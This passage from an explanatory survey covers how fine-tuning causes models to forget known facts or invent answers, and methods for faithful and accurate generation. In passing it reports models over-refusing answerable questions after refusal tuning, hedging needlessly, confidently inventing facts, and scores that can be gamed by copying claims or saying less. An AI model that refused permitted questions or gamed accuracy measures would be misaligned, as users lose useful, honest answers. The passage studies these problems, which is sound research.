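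Real tuning data is messier than a list of obscure facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a dataset of general requests and responses that mention facts only in passing. They had a larger model judge the quality of the tuned model's responses to 200 instructions, and they measured its factual accuracy on 229 questions about facts it had known well before tuning.

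| Training | Responses preferred to the reference | Factual accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 82% |
| Standard SFT | 51% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 52% | 85% |
| Attention only | 47% | 86% |

The ranking agrees with the controlled experiment, but the effect is much smaller than the paper's headline figure. Kaplan and colleagues report a 7.4-point drop for standard SFT, measured from the highest accuracy any run reached at any time. Measured from the model's starting accuracy, the drop is 2.6 points, or about six questions out of 229. Forgetting may be a minor problem in ordinary instruction tuning, and a serious one mainly when developers use tuning to teach many new facts.

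### Why learning about Bergadena changes the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues then invented places to find out what causes the forgetting. Some had name-like labels made from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They assigned each place a real country at random and tuned the model until it had memorised every assignment. Both kinds of place were equally unknown to the model, so if any unknown fact does harm, both should cause similar damage.

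With a million new facts, the name-like places lowered the model's accuracy on real places it had known by 39 points. The random identifiers lowered it by only 0 to 4 points, regardless of their number. This difference is also hard to explain by a shortage of storage space, since a million identifiers need storage too.

Kaplan and colleagues made intermediate labels by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of random identifiers, and tuned on 10,000 facts of each kind. The damage from these labels fell between that from invented names and that from random identifiers. The table also gives the average similarity, before tuning, between the model's internal representations of the labels and those of real cities. A similarity of 1 would mean that the representations point in the same direction.

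| Label | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |

Their explanation treats the model's factual memory as one big matrix $W$. Every subject $x$ has a key, a vector $k_x$ that represents it inside the network, and every answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The score for answer $y$ to a question about $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$, and the model gives the answer with the highest score. One training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, changes the matrix by

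$$\Delta W_j = \eta\,(u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j)\,k_{x_j}^\top,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. But the same matrix also stores every other fact. For some other subject $x_h$, the score of answer $y$ changes by

$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_{a_j} - \bar{u}_j\rangle \cdot \langle k_{x_j},\, k_{x_h}\rangle.$$

Suppose the new fact is that Bergadena is in Greece. The first part of the formula is the strength of the push towards "Greece", and the second is how much of that push reaches another place. Bergadena and Milan have similar keys, so a good part of it reaches Milan. Learning that Loc_fcfb46ee is in Greece pushes just as hard, but its key has little in common with Milan's, so little of the push reaches Milan. One push will seldom change an answer, but as thousands accumulate, "Greece" or some other country may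 overtake "Italy" as the model's answer for Milan. The model should first get facts wrong where the right answer had only a narrow lead. This agrees with the small model's results under standard SFT, where accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points.

The theory is a simplification. It holds the keys fixed during tuning, although Kaplan and colleagues observed them moving. Its proof also assumes that no two new facts have the same answer, but the experiment repeated the same countries as answers. The researchers claim only that the theory predicts which kinds of label do more damage than others, not how much.

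### What is left of the behaviour-cloning argument

Kaplan and colleagues regard the difference between names and identifiers as evidence against behaviour cloning, because the form of the label shouldn't matter if the model is only learning a habit of answering without grounds. Interference does look like a better explanation of why models lose facts they once knew. It also fits the finding that the internal representations of known places moved about twice as far when the model learned name-like places as when it learned identifiers, and that self-distillation removed the difference.

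But this barely affects Schulman's original argument, which is about questions the model can't answer, because the test set contained only facts the model knew well. A model tuned on a million random identifiers might still place Milan in Italy but invent a country for any village it has never come across, and it would count as a complete success in this experiment.

A defender of behaviour cloning could also argue that, because random identifiers look nothing like city names, a model could learn to give memorised or invented answers for identifiers and still recall what it knows about real cities. The intermediate labels don't settle whether this happens, because the more a label resembles a name, the harder it is to tell apart from one. The interference experiments tested only questions about which country a place is in, so they don't directly explain why learning locations made PaLM 2-S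 worse at naming founders.

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) report a result that the simplest version of interference does not predict. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and continued the pretraining of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to teach the model facts about some of them. They then tuned the model on questions about these known people and other, unknown people in varying proportions, and tested it on known people who had not appeared in the tuning data.

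When all the tuning questions about one attribute concerned unknown people, accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. Dang and colleagues then used unknown people in only some of those questions. When they kept the remaining questions about known people, accuracy declined slowly until unknown facts dominated. When they deleted those remaining questions, even a small number of questions about unknown people severely reduced accuracy. Both versions contained the same number of new facts, but only the first also trained the model to retrieve that attribute for known people.

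One possible explanation is that the model learns separate habits for each kind of question. If it can't retrieve the answer to any training question about universities, it learns not to retrieve universities. Dang and colleagues found that such models attended less to the person's name in the question, which fits this explanation. Alternatively, questions with known answers may reinforce stored facts that the new facts would otherwise disrupt. Under either explanation, known facts should help. Dang and colleagues used this idea in KnownPatch, which adds a small number of known facts near the end of training. They report that it restores attention to the name and substantially reduces the errors. This would take less work than sorting an entire tuning set by which facts the model already has.

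### What a model says when it does not know

To test the behaviour-cloning argument directly, one has to look at unfamiliar test questions, as Kang and colleagues did. They start from the difficulty of learning unfamiliar examples one by one. For a familiar question, pretraining has already linked the question to its answer, and tuning can use the link. For an unfamiliar one there is no link. The model can still reduce its loss by learning what the answers to such questions are generally like. The best it can do without using the question at all is a "blind guess",

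$$P_{\mathrm{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} \mathcal{L}(P, s_i),$$

where $P$ is a single distribution over responses that the model uses for every unfamiliar question, and $s_i$ is the target or reward that comes with example $i$. Kang and colleagues' hypothesis is that a tuned model falls back on this distribution when it meets an unfamiliar question later.

For SFT, one can work out the blind guess exactly. Let $q(y)$ be the share of unfamiliar examples whose target is $y$. The average loss is then

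$$-\sum_y q(y)\log P(y) = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,P).$$

The entropy $H(q)$ depends only on the data, and the KL term is zero only when $P = q$. The blind guess therefore reproduces the mix of targets in the unfamiliar examples. The model will give a name if those targets are all people's names, and it will say "I don't know" if that is the target in every example.

Kang and colleagues tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a collection of exam questions with four options, A to D. They tuned one model on questions whose correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. They tuned a second on a set where the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, but the answers to unfamiliar ones were split equally between B and C. Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's average prediction moved towards 25%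 for each letter, and the second's moved towards 50% each for B and C, even when the correct answer was A or D.

They then moved to TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with short written answers, and counted a question as unfamiliar if the pretrained model got more than 6 of 12 sampled answers wrong. They tuned one model on the correct answer to every question, and a second on the same questions but with "I don't know" as the target for the unfamiliar ones. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model gave more wrong answers and the second said "I don't know" more often.

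A control model learned from the same number of "I don't know" targets, assigned without regard to how familiar the questions were. Its behaviour did not vary with familiarity. So including many refusals in the tuning data isn't enough; they have to be on questions that the model being tuned can't answer. This is good evidence for behaviour cloning in its original form, at least for test questions from the same source as the tuning data, the only kind Kang and colleagues used.

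The same idea applies to reinforcement learning, where the blind guess is the response with the highest average reward over the unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues compared two reward schemes. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and deducted 3 for a wrong one, but the first also deducted 3 for declining to answer, while the second gave 0.

The break-even rule for when to answer gives the first scheme a threshold of $(3-3)/(2+3) = 0$, so a model should always guess. The second has a threshold of $(3+0)/(2+3) = 60\%$. A random guess on MMLU is right a quarter of the time and earns $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average, which is better than the $-3$ for declining under the first scheme but worse than the 0 for declining under the second. Accordingly, on unfamiliar questions, models trained under the first scheme increasingly guessed, and those trained under the second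 increasingly declined.

Before RL under either scheme, Kang and colleagues used SFT to make the models decline about half the time on MMLU and 40% of the time on TriviaQA. RL can only reward refusals that the model produces. The results also don't establish that the models under the second scheme used 60% as their threshold for answering. The theory describes what happens when a model knows nothing relevant, and Kang and colleagues leave open what happens when it has partial knowledge, where the exact threshold matters most.

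### When the scorer is also guessing

For longer texts such as biographies, developers often can't check every response during RL, so they rely on a reward model, which is usually a language model with gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues found that the reward model also makes a blind guess when a statement is unfamiliar. If all the unfamiliar examples in its tuning data were correct, it rated unfamiliar statements favorably in general, and if they were all false, it rated them unfavorably.

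A reward model that gives low scores to some true but unfamiliar claims makes the language model more cautious, while one that gives high scores to invented claims teaches it to invent more. Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a reward model that would default to a low score when it couldn't judge a claim. They achieved this by training it on text written by the same pretrained model it was built from. That model is mostly wrong when it writes about things it doesn't know, so the unfamiliar claims in its text come with low scores. Reward models are usually trained on text from other sources. For comparison, Kang and colleagues used responses from GPT-3.5, a stronger model, which contain many true claims that the smaller model can't check.

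| Training | True claims in biographies | True claims in plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| RL with the usual reward model | 53% | 54% |
| RL with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

After training with the cautious reward model, the language model produced at least as many true claims as after SFT and far fewer false ones, so the gain did not come simply from writing less. However, the automatic fact-checker FActScore both supplied the scores for training the reward models and graded the final texts, so some of the improvement could be specific to that checker.

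### Losing facts and inventing them

Unfamiliar facts in the tuning data can thus do harm in two different ways.

| | Losing a known fact | Guessing at an unknown one |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The model now places Milan in Greece | The model invents a winner for an obscure award |
| Likely cause | New facts disturb similar ones in memory | The model copies the kind of response it saw for unfamiliar questions |
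| Main evidence | Gekhman and colleagues; Kaplan and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
| Remedies tested | Early stopping; self-distillation; training attention only | "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar questions; rewards that make declining better than guessing |

A method that helps a model retain known facts may not stop it from inventing answers to unfamiliar questions. Self-distillation keeps the model close to a teacher trained only on questions followed by answers, so it doesn't teach the model to decline. Early stopping may preserve the fact that Milan is in Italy, but after a few epochs of training on confident answers, the model can still make up the name of an award winner it doesn't know.

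Replacing the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know" might help with both. Gekhman and colleagues tried this on their tuning set, which was half Known and half Unknown facts. At the best stopping point, the model trained on the original answers got 43% of test questions right and 57% wrong. The model trained on the replacements answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, so overall it got 36% right, got 22% wrong and declined 41%. The share of wrong answers fell by more than half, and the share of right answers fell by about 7 points.

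Longer training then did much less harm. With the original answers, accuracy dropped by about 4 points between the best stopping point and 50 epochs. With the replacements, accuracy on attempted questions stayed at 61.8%, as expected if storing new facts causes the forgetting, because "I don't know" contains no new fact to store.

Interference could still cause over-refusal, though. Training the model to say "I don't know" about Bergadena should also make it somewhat more likely to say so about Milan. The share of questions answered fell from 58.7% to 55.6% with longer training, which is consistent with this, but the experiment wasn't designed to test it.

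Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, observed both problems in a single small model trained from scratch on biographies of invented people. The model first learned the overall frequency of each attribute value, such as a birthplace or employer. For a while it predicted from these frequencies alone, and its loss stayed at their entropy, $H(q)$. Then it began to learn facts about individuals, and at the same time became overconfident about people it had never seen. Further training on new people quickly corrupted what its feed-forward layers had stored about the old ones.

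The overconfidence doesn't quite fit the idea that a model falls back on a blind guess, since a blind guess would spread its probability over many birthplaces. Kang and colleagues' MMLU results are averages over many questions, and an average of 25% per letter could include confident guesses spread evenly across the letters. The timing also matters for the behaviour-cloning argument, because in this small model confident invention appeared before any fine-tuning, as a side effect of learning to recall facts. If large models develop in the same way, tuning on unfamiliar answers reinforces an existing tendency, and removing those answers from the tuning data would not be enough to teach a model to decline to answer.

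## Method trials: training a model to write from supplied facts

A model that has never learned who won an award can still name the winner if the input includes the name. Fact-conditioned generation depends on this. But if the model is trained to imitate a response containing a claim that the supplied text doesn't support, it lowers its loss by learning to make unsupported claims, even though it has a text to draw on.

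Such targets are common. WikiBio, a dataset from 2016, pairs tables of facts about people with sentences from their Wikipedia biographies, and 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the table.

### Labelling unfaithful examples instead of deleting them

In *Controlled Hallucinations*, Katja Filippova trained a small network on all of WikiBio, putting one of five labels in front of each input to show how much of the target sentence the table failed to support. The network learns from all the data what a biography sounds like, and from the labels which kind of sentence goes with each label. Anyone using it afterwards always supplies the most faithful label. Filippova had first tried deleting the bad examples and training on only the cleanest fifth of the data, but the network's sentences left out too much.

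Filippova tried two ways of scoring the examples. The simpler one counts words:

$$\mathrm{hal}(x, y) = 1 - \frac{|W_y \cap W_x|}{|W_y|},$$

where $W_x$ is the set of words in the table and $W_y$ the set in the sentence. This penalises reasonable inferences. One man's table listed his clubs and his years as a manager but had no entry for occupation, so "footballer and manager" counted as unsupported.

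The other method compares two networks, only one of which is given the table. Suppose the table gives a person's profession but not her nationality, and the target calls her "a french writer". The network with the table predicts "writer" and gives "french" almost no probability. The network without it gives "french" a small probability, as it would any nationality. The score is the share of words in the target that the first network predicts wrongly and the second gives a higher probability than the first does.

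Human raters judged 51% of the ordinary network's sentences faithful, 76% with the word-count labels, and 66% with the two-network labels. The word-count version covered slightly fewer table entries per sentence than the ordinary network (4.3 versus 4.5), while the two-network version covered as many.

Rashkin, Reitter and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing Faithfulness in Knowledge-Grounded Dialogue with Controllable Features*, applied the idea to conversation. Their data came from pairs of people chatting, one of whom could consult Wikipedia. People embellish when they chat. In 44% of the training responses the speaker used the first person, and an automatic classifier judged that only 23% followed from the Wikipedia passage. Rashkin and colleagues labelled each response for whether it avoided the first person, how many of its words came from the passage, and whether the classifier thought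 the passage implied it. The training loss is

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P(y_i \mid y_{<i}, x, e, c),$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $e$ the passage and $c$ the labels. Apart from $c$, this is ordinary SFT.

With the labels set for faithfulness, the classifier accepted 89% of responses from T5, a Google model, up from 45%. The increase was about the same on topics absent from the training conversations (45% to 90%), which suggests that the gain carries over to new topics. But the same classifier had supplied the training labels, so human ratings are a more independent check. The average human rating for faithfulness rose from 3.7 to 4.6 out of 5, while relevance fell slightly, but the raters saw only conversations on topics that the training data covered.

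A response can also take its words from the passage and still be wrong. A GPT-2 model with the labels was asked whether George Foreman invented the grill named after him, and was given a passage crediting Michael Boehm. It replied "yes, he did it by michael boehm of batavia, illinois".

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, added context during continued pretraining but didn't supply facts when the models later generated text. Developers often cut documents into chunks for training, so a model may read that "he" served as a senator from Illinois without being told who "he" is. Lee, Ping and colleagues therefore put the title of the Wikipedia article in front of every sentence. They also dropped the loss on the first half of each sentence, because the facts tend to come later. In "Samuel Witwer's father is a Lutheran minister",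 for example, only "a Lutheran minister" can be false.

The measure was the share of names, dates and other entities in the generated text that were missing from the relevant Wikipedia article. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, further training on plain Wikipedia text barely changed this share (52.4% before, 52.5% after). Adding titles to that text cut it to 34.4%, and changing the loss as well cut it to 31.6%. For a model with 530 billion parameters, the two changes together cut it from 33.3% to 18.3%.

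Training on plain Wikipedia text failed, which suggests that true training text isn't enough if the model can't identify its subject. But Wikipedia was both the training material and the source used to check the answers, so the experiment can't show whether the models became more accurate about anything else.

### Checking claims instead of words

Rashkin and colleagues acknowledge that counting shared words can miss a change in meaning. A response that drops "not" still overlaps almost perfectly with its source. The claim-by-claim comparison that He and colleagues use avoids this problem. One language model extracts the claims from the response, and another judges whether each has an equivalent among the supplied claims.

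Suppose the input contains 10 claims and the response makes 12, of which 9 match supplied claims and 3 are additions. If each match is to a different supplied claim, precision is $9/12 = 75\%$ and recall is $9/10 = 90\%$. Their harmonic mean is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.90}{0.75 + 0.90} \approx 82\%.$$

He et al. use $F_1$ when the response must include every supplied claim, which they test with six tasks, such as writing a biography or answering a history question. They use precision alone when the response may include only some of the claims, which they test with two tasks, summarising news articles and answering questions about long documents.

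PIC-LM started as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model that was already instruction-tuned. Its developers took existing requests and responses, extracted the claims and added them to the input. They kept only the examples whose responses scored well against those claims, and used them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The same kind of filtering had worked badly for Filippova, but her network had to learn to write from the filtered data, whereas Llama could already write.

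Preference tuning came next. For each example, He and colleagues deleted some of the claims at random and had the SFT model write a new response from the rest. Suppose a request for a short biography of Marie Curie comes with three claims: she was born in Warsaw, she worked in Paris and she won two Nobel Prizes. Deleting the claim about the prizes leads to a shorter biography without them. The two biographies can then form a preference pair in either of two ways:

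| Claims in the input | Better response | Worse response | What the pair discourages |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Mentions the prizes | Leaves them out | Omitting a supplied claim |
| Warsaw and Paris only | Leaves the prizes out | Mentions them | Adding a claim |

In the second arrangement, the worse response is entirely true, and the model learns to avoid it only because its claim about the prizes is not among the supplied facts. Training for faithfulness therefore differs from training for truth even when every fact in the data is correct.

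Choosing between the arrangements at random could teach the model to prefer biographies that leave out something essential. He and colleagues therefore asked how plausible each response is as an answer to the request alone. They computed

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\log p(y_{\mathrm{orig}} \mid I) - \log p(y_{\mathrm{short}} \mid I)}{L}\right),$$

where $I$ is the request without any claims, $p$ comes from a reference model, and the probabilities cover only the last $L$ tokens of each response. The function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the result is above a chosen threshold, the original response is much the better answer, and the pair teaches the model to prefer it. Otherwise the pair teaches the model to prefer the shorter one. The final step was a form of DPO that corrects for length.

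| Model | $F_1$, all claims required | Flawless responses | Precision, subset allowed | Flawless responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.1% | 3.7% | 73.6% | 36.7% |
| After SFT | 81.9% | 11.7% | 87.6% | 57.8% |
| After SFT and DPO (PIC-LM) | 91.0% | 28.0% | 93.3% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% | 27.9% | 90.2% | 67.7% |

An 8-billion-parameter model thus caught up with GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on average scores, but it was still unreliable. When it was allowed to use only a subset of the supplied facts, nearly half of its responses contained at least one unsupported claim. In this setting, DPO raised average precision but made flawless responses slightly rarer. Length may be one reason, since He and colleagues noticed that PIC-LM had trouble keeping its news summaries within 20 to 25 words, and a longer summary has more chances to include an error.

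He et al. report that even the best models hallucinate in over 70% of responses when all claims are required, but this figure includes responses that only omit something. In the two tasks where only additions count, a measure closer to what most people mean by hallucination, GPT-4o made an unsupported claim in about a third of its responses.

A model could also get a perfect score by copying the list of claims. To check for this, He and colleagues had a separate model rate how well each response carried out the request, on a scale from 1 to 5. Copied lists averaged 2.0, while PIC-LM averaged 3.9, slightly above the original Llama model.

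### When the supplied facts contradict memory

He et al. wrote 111 biography tasks in two versions, one accurate and one with the names swapped, so that Oscar Wilde, for example, discovers quantum mechanics. The swapped version tests whether a model follows the input when it conflicts with the model's memory. Since the tasks are otherwise the same, the difference in results between the two versions is mostly the effect of that conflict.

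| Model | $F_1$, accurate claims | $F_1$, swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 83.5% | 23.7% |
| After SFT | 87.2% | 71.7% |
| PIC-LM | 96.0% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.0% | 74.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 93.1% | 1.0% |

He et al. did not deliberately train PIC-LM on false claims, but the gap between the versions still shrank from 60 points to 15. This is some of the better evidence that training on supplied facts transfers to inputs unlike the tuning data. The model seems to have learned a general preference for its input over its memory, although only 3.6% of its swapped biographies were flawless.

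The swapped biographies also account for a lot of the improvement in average $F_1$, which rises from 69% to 91% across the six tasks that require all claims. Without the swapped biographies, the average rises from 78% to 93%.

Claude scored 1% for a different reason, which is that it refused to write biographies it recognised as false. This is a near-total failure by the test's standards, but a reader who wanted to know about Oscar Wilde would be better served by the refusal than by the false biography PIC-LM wrote as instructed. He and colleagues concede that letting the user's facts override everything the model learned in training is an extreme position that won't suit every use.

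### Facts from a search engine or another model

Real search results, unlike the benchmark's claims, may be irrelevant, repetitive or contradictory. He and colleagues therefore also tested PIC-LM on 948 ambiguous questions, such as who ruled France in 1830, which has more than one right answer. They retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question, broke the passages into claims and counted how many expected answers appeared in PIC-LM's response.

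Llama 3.1 8B Instruct included 31% of the expected answers from memory and 52.5% with the retrieved claims. PIC-LM included 61.5%, compared with 56.2% for the best competing method, which adjusts Llama's token probabilities during generation to favour the input. So the training still helps when the claims are noisy. But this measure counts correct answers and ignores false statements, so it favours models that repeat more of the claims they receive.

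A second experiment used no outside source. Llama 3.3 70B drafted an answer, wrote questions to check the draft, answered each question several times and kept the claims that won a majority vote. A smaller model then wrote the final response from those claims. One task was to name people with a given occupation who were born in a given place, and the researchers checked the responses with Google Search.

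| Final writer | Claims that were true |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, no checked claims | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 66% |
| Ministral 8B Instruct | 84% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 85% |
| PIC-LM | 86% |

PIC-LM does much better than the model it was built from, but three of these models are within the margin of error of one another. Much of the improvement over 19% comes from supplying checked claims, which more than tripled even the untrained Llama model's accuracy. Training a model to write faithfully can't make up for poor claims from the earlier stages. On a harder task, where each question had several answers scattered across different sources, PIC-LM's $F_1$ was still only 22.6%, compared with 13.5% for the untrained model.

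### Training with a text and training without one

Every example used to train PIC-LM came with claims. Ordinary instruction-tuning data mixes examples with and without a supplied text, and those without one can undo what the model learns from the others. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Context-Parametric Inversion*, found that a model's reliance on supplied text first rises during instruction tuning and then falls. According to He and colleagues' summary of the paper's theory, examples that don't depend on the text eventually dominate the weight updates.

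*Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, by Lee, Yoon and colleagues, examined the two kinds of training separately. An earlier version, *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025), describes an experiment with 29,000 examples. One model learned to produce each response from the request alone, and the other learned to produce the same response with a relevant text placed before it. The loss covers only the response, so training does not reward memorising the text.

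Both models then answered questions from 11 datasets with a text in the input. Training with texts raised average accuracy by 3.8 to 6.3 points, depending on the base model. It raised accuracy by 12 to 21 points on NQ-Conflict, a dataset built to expose failures to use the supplied text. The gains come partly from practice, since the comparison model had not been tuned on this format.

Without a text at test time, the model trained with texts did no better than the one trained without them, and sometimes did worse. The researchers suggest that it gradually forgets facts because it never has to recall them during training. Dang and colleagues similarly found that models got worse at recalling an attribute when the tuning data gave them no practice doing so. When the loss also covered the text, the model kept more of its knowledge but relied less on the text.

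The researchers also tried training on texts and responses that contradicted what the model had already learned. Average accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 59.2% for training on texts that mostly agreed with what it had learned and 49.1% for texts full of facts new to it. PIC-LM also succeeded with the swapped biographies without deliberate training on false claims, so such training may be less useful for handling conflicts than one would expect.

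The researchers propose switching between the two models depending on whether a text is available. *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* shows how to combine them in one model. Like Filippova's method, it adds an indicator to the training input, but this one marks examples whose responses depend on the supplied context. In tests with three models on four tasks, this largely preserved the ability to use context without harming performance on general instructions. Both approaches still need a way to judge whether the available text is any good.

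### Passages that do not contain the answer

A search can return passages that look relevant but don't help. The model should then answer from memory if it can and otherwise decline. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, tested this with short factual questions. They sorted the questions into Gekhman and colleagues' four levels, based on how reliably the model could answer from memory, and treated the top two levels as questions it should answer. They then supplied ten passages, chosen so that even the irrelevant ones resembled the question.

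Zhou and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Qwen 2.5 7B. R-tuning, a standard form of refusal tuning, uses questions without passages and trains the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't know the answer. Another version puts irrelevant passages before each question and trains the model to give the right answer if it already knows it and to say "I don't know" otherwise. This version directly trains the model to handle text that doesn't contain the answer. A third mixes relevant and irrelevant passages and always trains the model to give the right answer. The shares below follow from the refusal rates and precision they report.

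| Passages at test time | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten irrelevant | None | 11% | 53% | 36% |
| | R-tuning | 8% | 20% | 72% |
| | Irrelevant passages, with refusals | 33% | 24% | 42% |
| | Mixed passages, no refusals | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | None | 86% | 14% | 0% |
| | R-tuning | 79% | 14% | 7% |
| | Irrelevant passages, with refusals | 64% | 13% | 23% |
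| | Mixed passages, no refusals | 82% | 18% | 0% |

The irrelevant passages greatly worsened the untrained model's performance. Without any passages, it answered about 40% of the questions correctly and declined 3%. With ten irrelevant passages, it answered 11% correctly and declined 36% of the questions it should have been able to answer from memory.

R-tuning made this worse, raising over-refusal from 36% to 68% of those questions. It cut wrong answers by more than half, but mainly because the model declined about twice as many questions. The refusal tuning transferred badly. The model had learned to decline on questions without passages, and distracting passages made it decline questions it could answer.

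Training with irrelevant passages helped a lot when the test passages were also irrelevant. The trained model gave three times as many right answers as the untrained one and fewer than half as many wrong ones. But when one passage contained the answer, the trained model was right only 64% of the time, compared with 86% for the untrained model, and gave about as many wrong answers. It had learned to decline whenever it couldn't answer from memory, so it often declined even when the answer was in the input.

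Training on mixed passages without refusals avoided that loss, but the resulting model never declines to answer. Given only irrelevant passages, it answered 57% of the questions wrongly, about the same as the untrained model without passages. None of the training recipes Zhou and colleagues tried did well in both conditions.

Zhou and colleagues had more success by adding a decision step outside the model. Their procedure samples several answers with and without the passages and measures how much they disagree. It uses this to estimate whether the model knows the answer itself or the passages help, and considers refusal only if neither is true. For the model trained with irrelevant passages and refusals, the procedure raised the share of correct answers and proper refusals from 62% to 73% when ten irrelevant passages were supplied. But the cutoffs were chosen by searching for the best values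 on development data, and other kinds of question may need new ones.

### Passages that are false

A false passage, unlike an irrelevant one, gives a model a reason to change its answer. Two studies from 2026 suggest that ordinary instruction tuning offers some protection against this. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on prompts that stated a belief contrary to the model's memory. The base models were usually at least as likely as the tuned versions to agree with the stated belief. Qwen3-8B was an exception. Its tuned version agreed 18.1% more on average than its base model.

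*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) found that the protection depends heavily on how a false claim is presented. Tuned models rejected a false claim more often than base models when the input merely asserted it, but the difference nearly disappeared when a coherent passage supported the claim. Search engines usually return coherent passages, whether or not they are true.

The drop in reliance on supplied text that Goyal and colleagues treat as a defect can therefore also help a model resist falsehoods. Whether more reliance is desirable depends on how the text compares with the model's memory. Let $p$ be the share of claims in a response that the supplied text supports, $s$ the share of those that are true, and $m$ the share of the remaining claims, which the model adds from memory, that are true. The share of true claims overall is

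$$ps + (1-p)m = m + p(s - m).$$

Raising precision ($p$) makes a response more accurate only if supported claims are true more often than claims the model adds from memory ($s > m$). Suppose 80% of what a model adds from memory is true, and training raises precision from 74% to 93%, about as much as it did for PIC-LM. If 95% of the supported claims are true, the share of all claims that are true rises from 91% to 94%. If only 60% of the supported claims are true, the share falls from 65% to 61%.

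When the model is perfectly faithful ($p = 1$), only $s$ matters, so every claim in the response is true only if every supplied claim it uses is true. If the supplied text doesn't contain the answer, a strictly faithful model can avoid error only by leaving the question unanswered, even when it could answer correctly without the text.

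## Method trials: tuning a model to answer more accurately from memory

Many requests come without a supplied text, so the model has to answer from memory. Trials of tuning for this purpose mostly ask for long answers, such as biographies, and count the true claims $T$ and false claims $F$ in each. Accuracy is then

$$\frac{T}{T+F}.$$

A model can raise the share of its claims that are true by making more true claims or fewer false ones, and the easiest way to make fewer false claims is to make fewer claims of any kind. For example, a model that goes from 20 true and 20 false claims to 8 true and 2 false raises its accuracy from 50% to 80%, but gives the reader 12 fewer true claims.

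### InstructGPT and human preferences

InstructGPT, OpenAI's tuned version of GPT-3, was an early large trial of instruction tuning. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes its three training steps. First, 40 contractors wrote responses for SFT, which used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked alternative responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the researchers used RL on 31,000 prompts to raise the scores the reward model gave to InstructGPT's responses. The reward included no separate check that a response's claims were true.

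On tasks with a supplied text, such as summarising, InstructGPT made up content in 21% of responses, compared with 41% for GPT-3. These figures measure faithfulness errors, so they don't show that the model answered more accurately from memory.

The evidence on answering from memory comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. According to the paper's introduction, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section calls the improvements "small but significant". One version with 1.3 billion parameters did slightly worse than GPT-3 at the same size. When the prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" if uncertain, InstructGPT avoided falsehoods partly by answering less, tending towards truthful but uninformative replies.

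InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. Asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it replied that some experts believe a sock helps the brain come out of its altered state. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training set contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to reject them. The model also hedged too much, probably because the contractors had instructions to reward humility. For example, it said nobody could accurately predict what happens to a pumpkin hit by a cannonball at high speed.

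### Ranking a model's own answers by accuracy

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced FactTune, a method that trains a model directly for accuracy without human labels. The model writes several responses to the same request, GPT-3.5 breaks each response into claims, and an automatic procedure scores the claims. DPO then trains the model to favor the response with the higher average score in each pair.

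Suppose the request is for a biography of the cellist Yo-Yo Ma, whose birthplace is Paris and whose birth year is 1955. Response A calls him a flautist, born in Paris in 1951. Response B calls him a cellist, born in Paris in 1951. One version of FactTune checks each claim against Wikipedia with FActScore. Response A gets one claim out of three right and B gets two, so B wins, despite the wrong year. The DPO loss for this pair is

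$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{P_\theta(B \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{P_\theta(A \mid x)}{P_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}\right),$$

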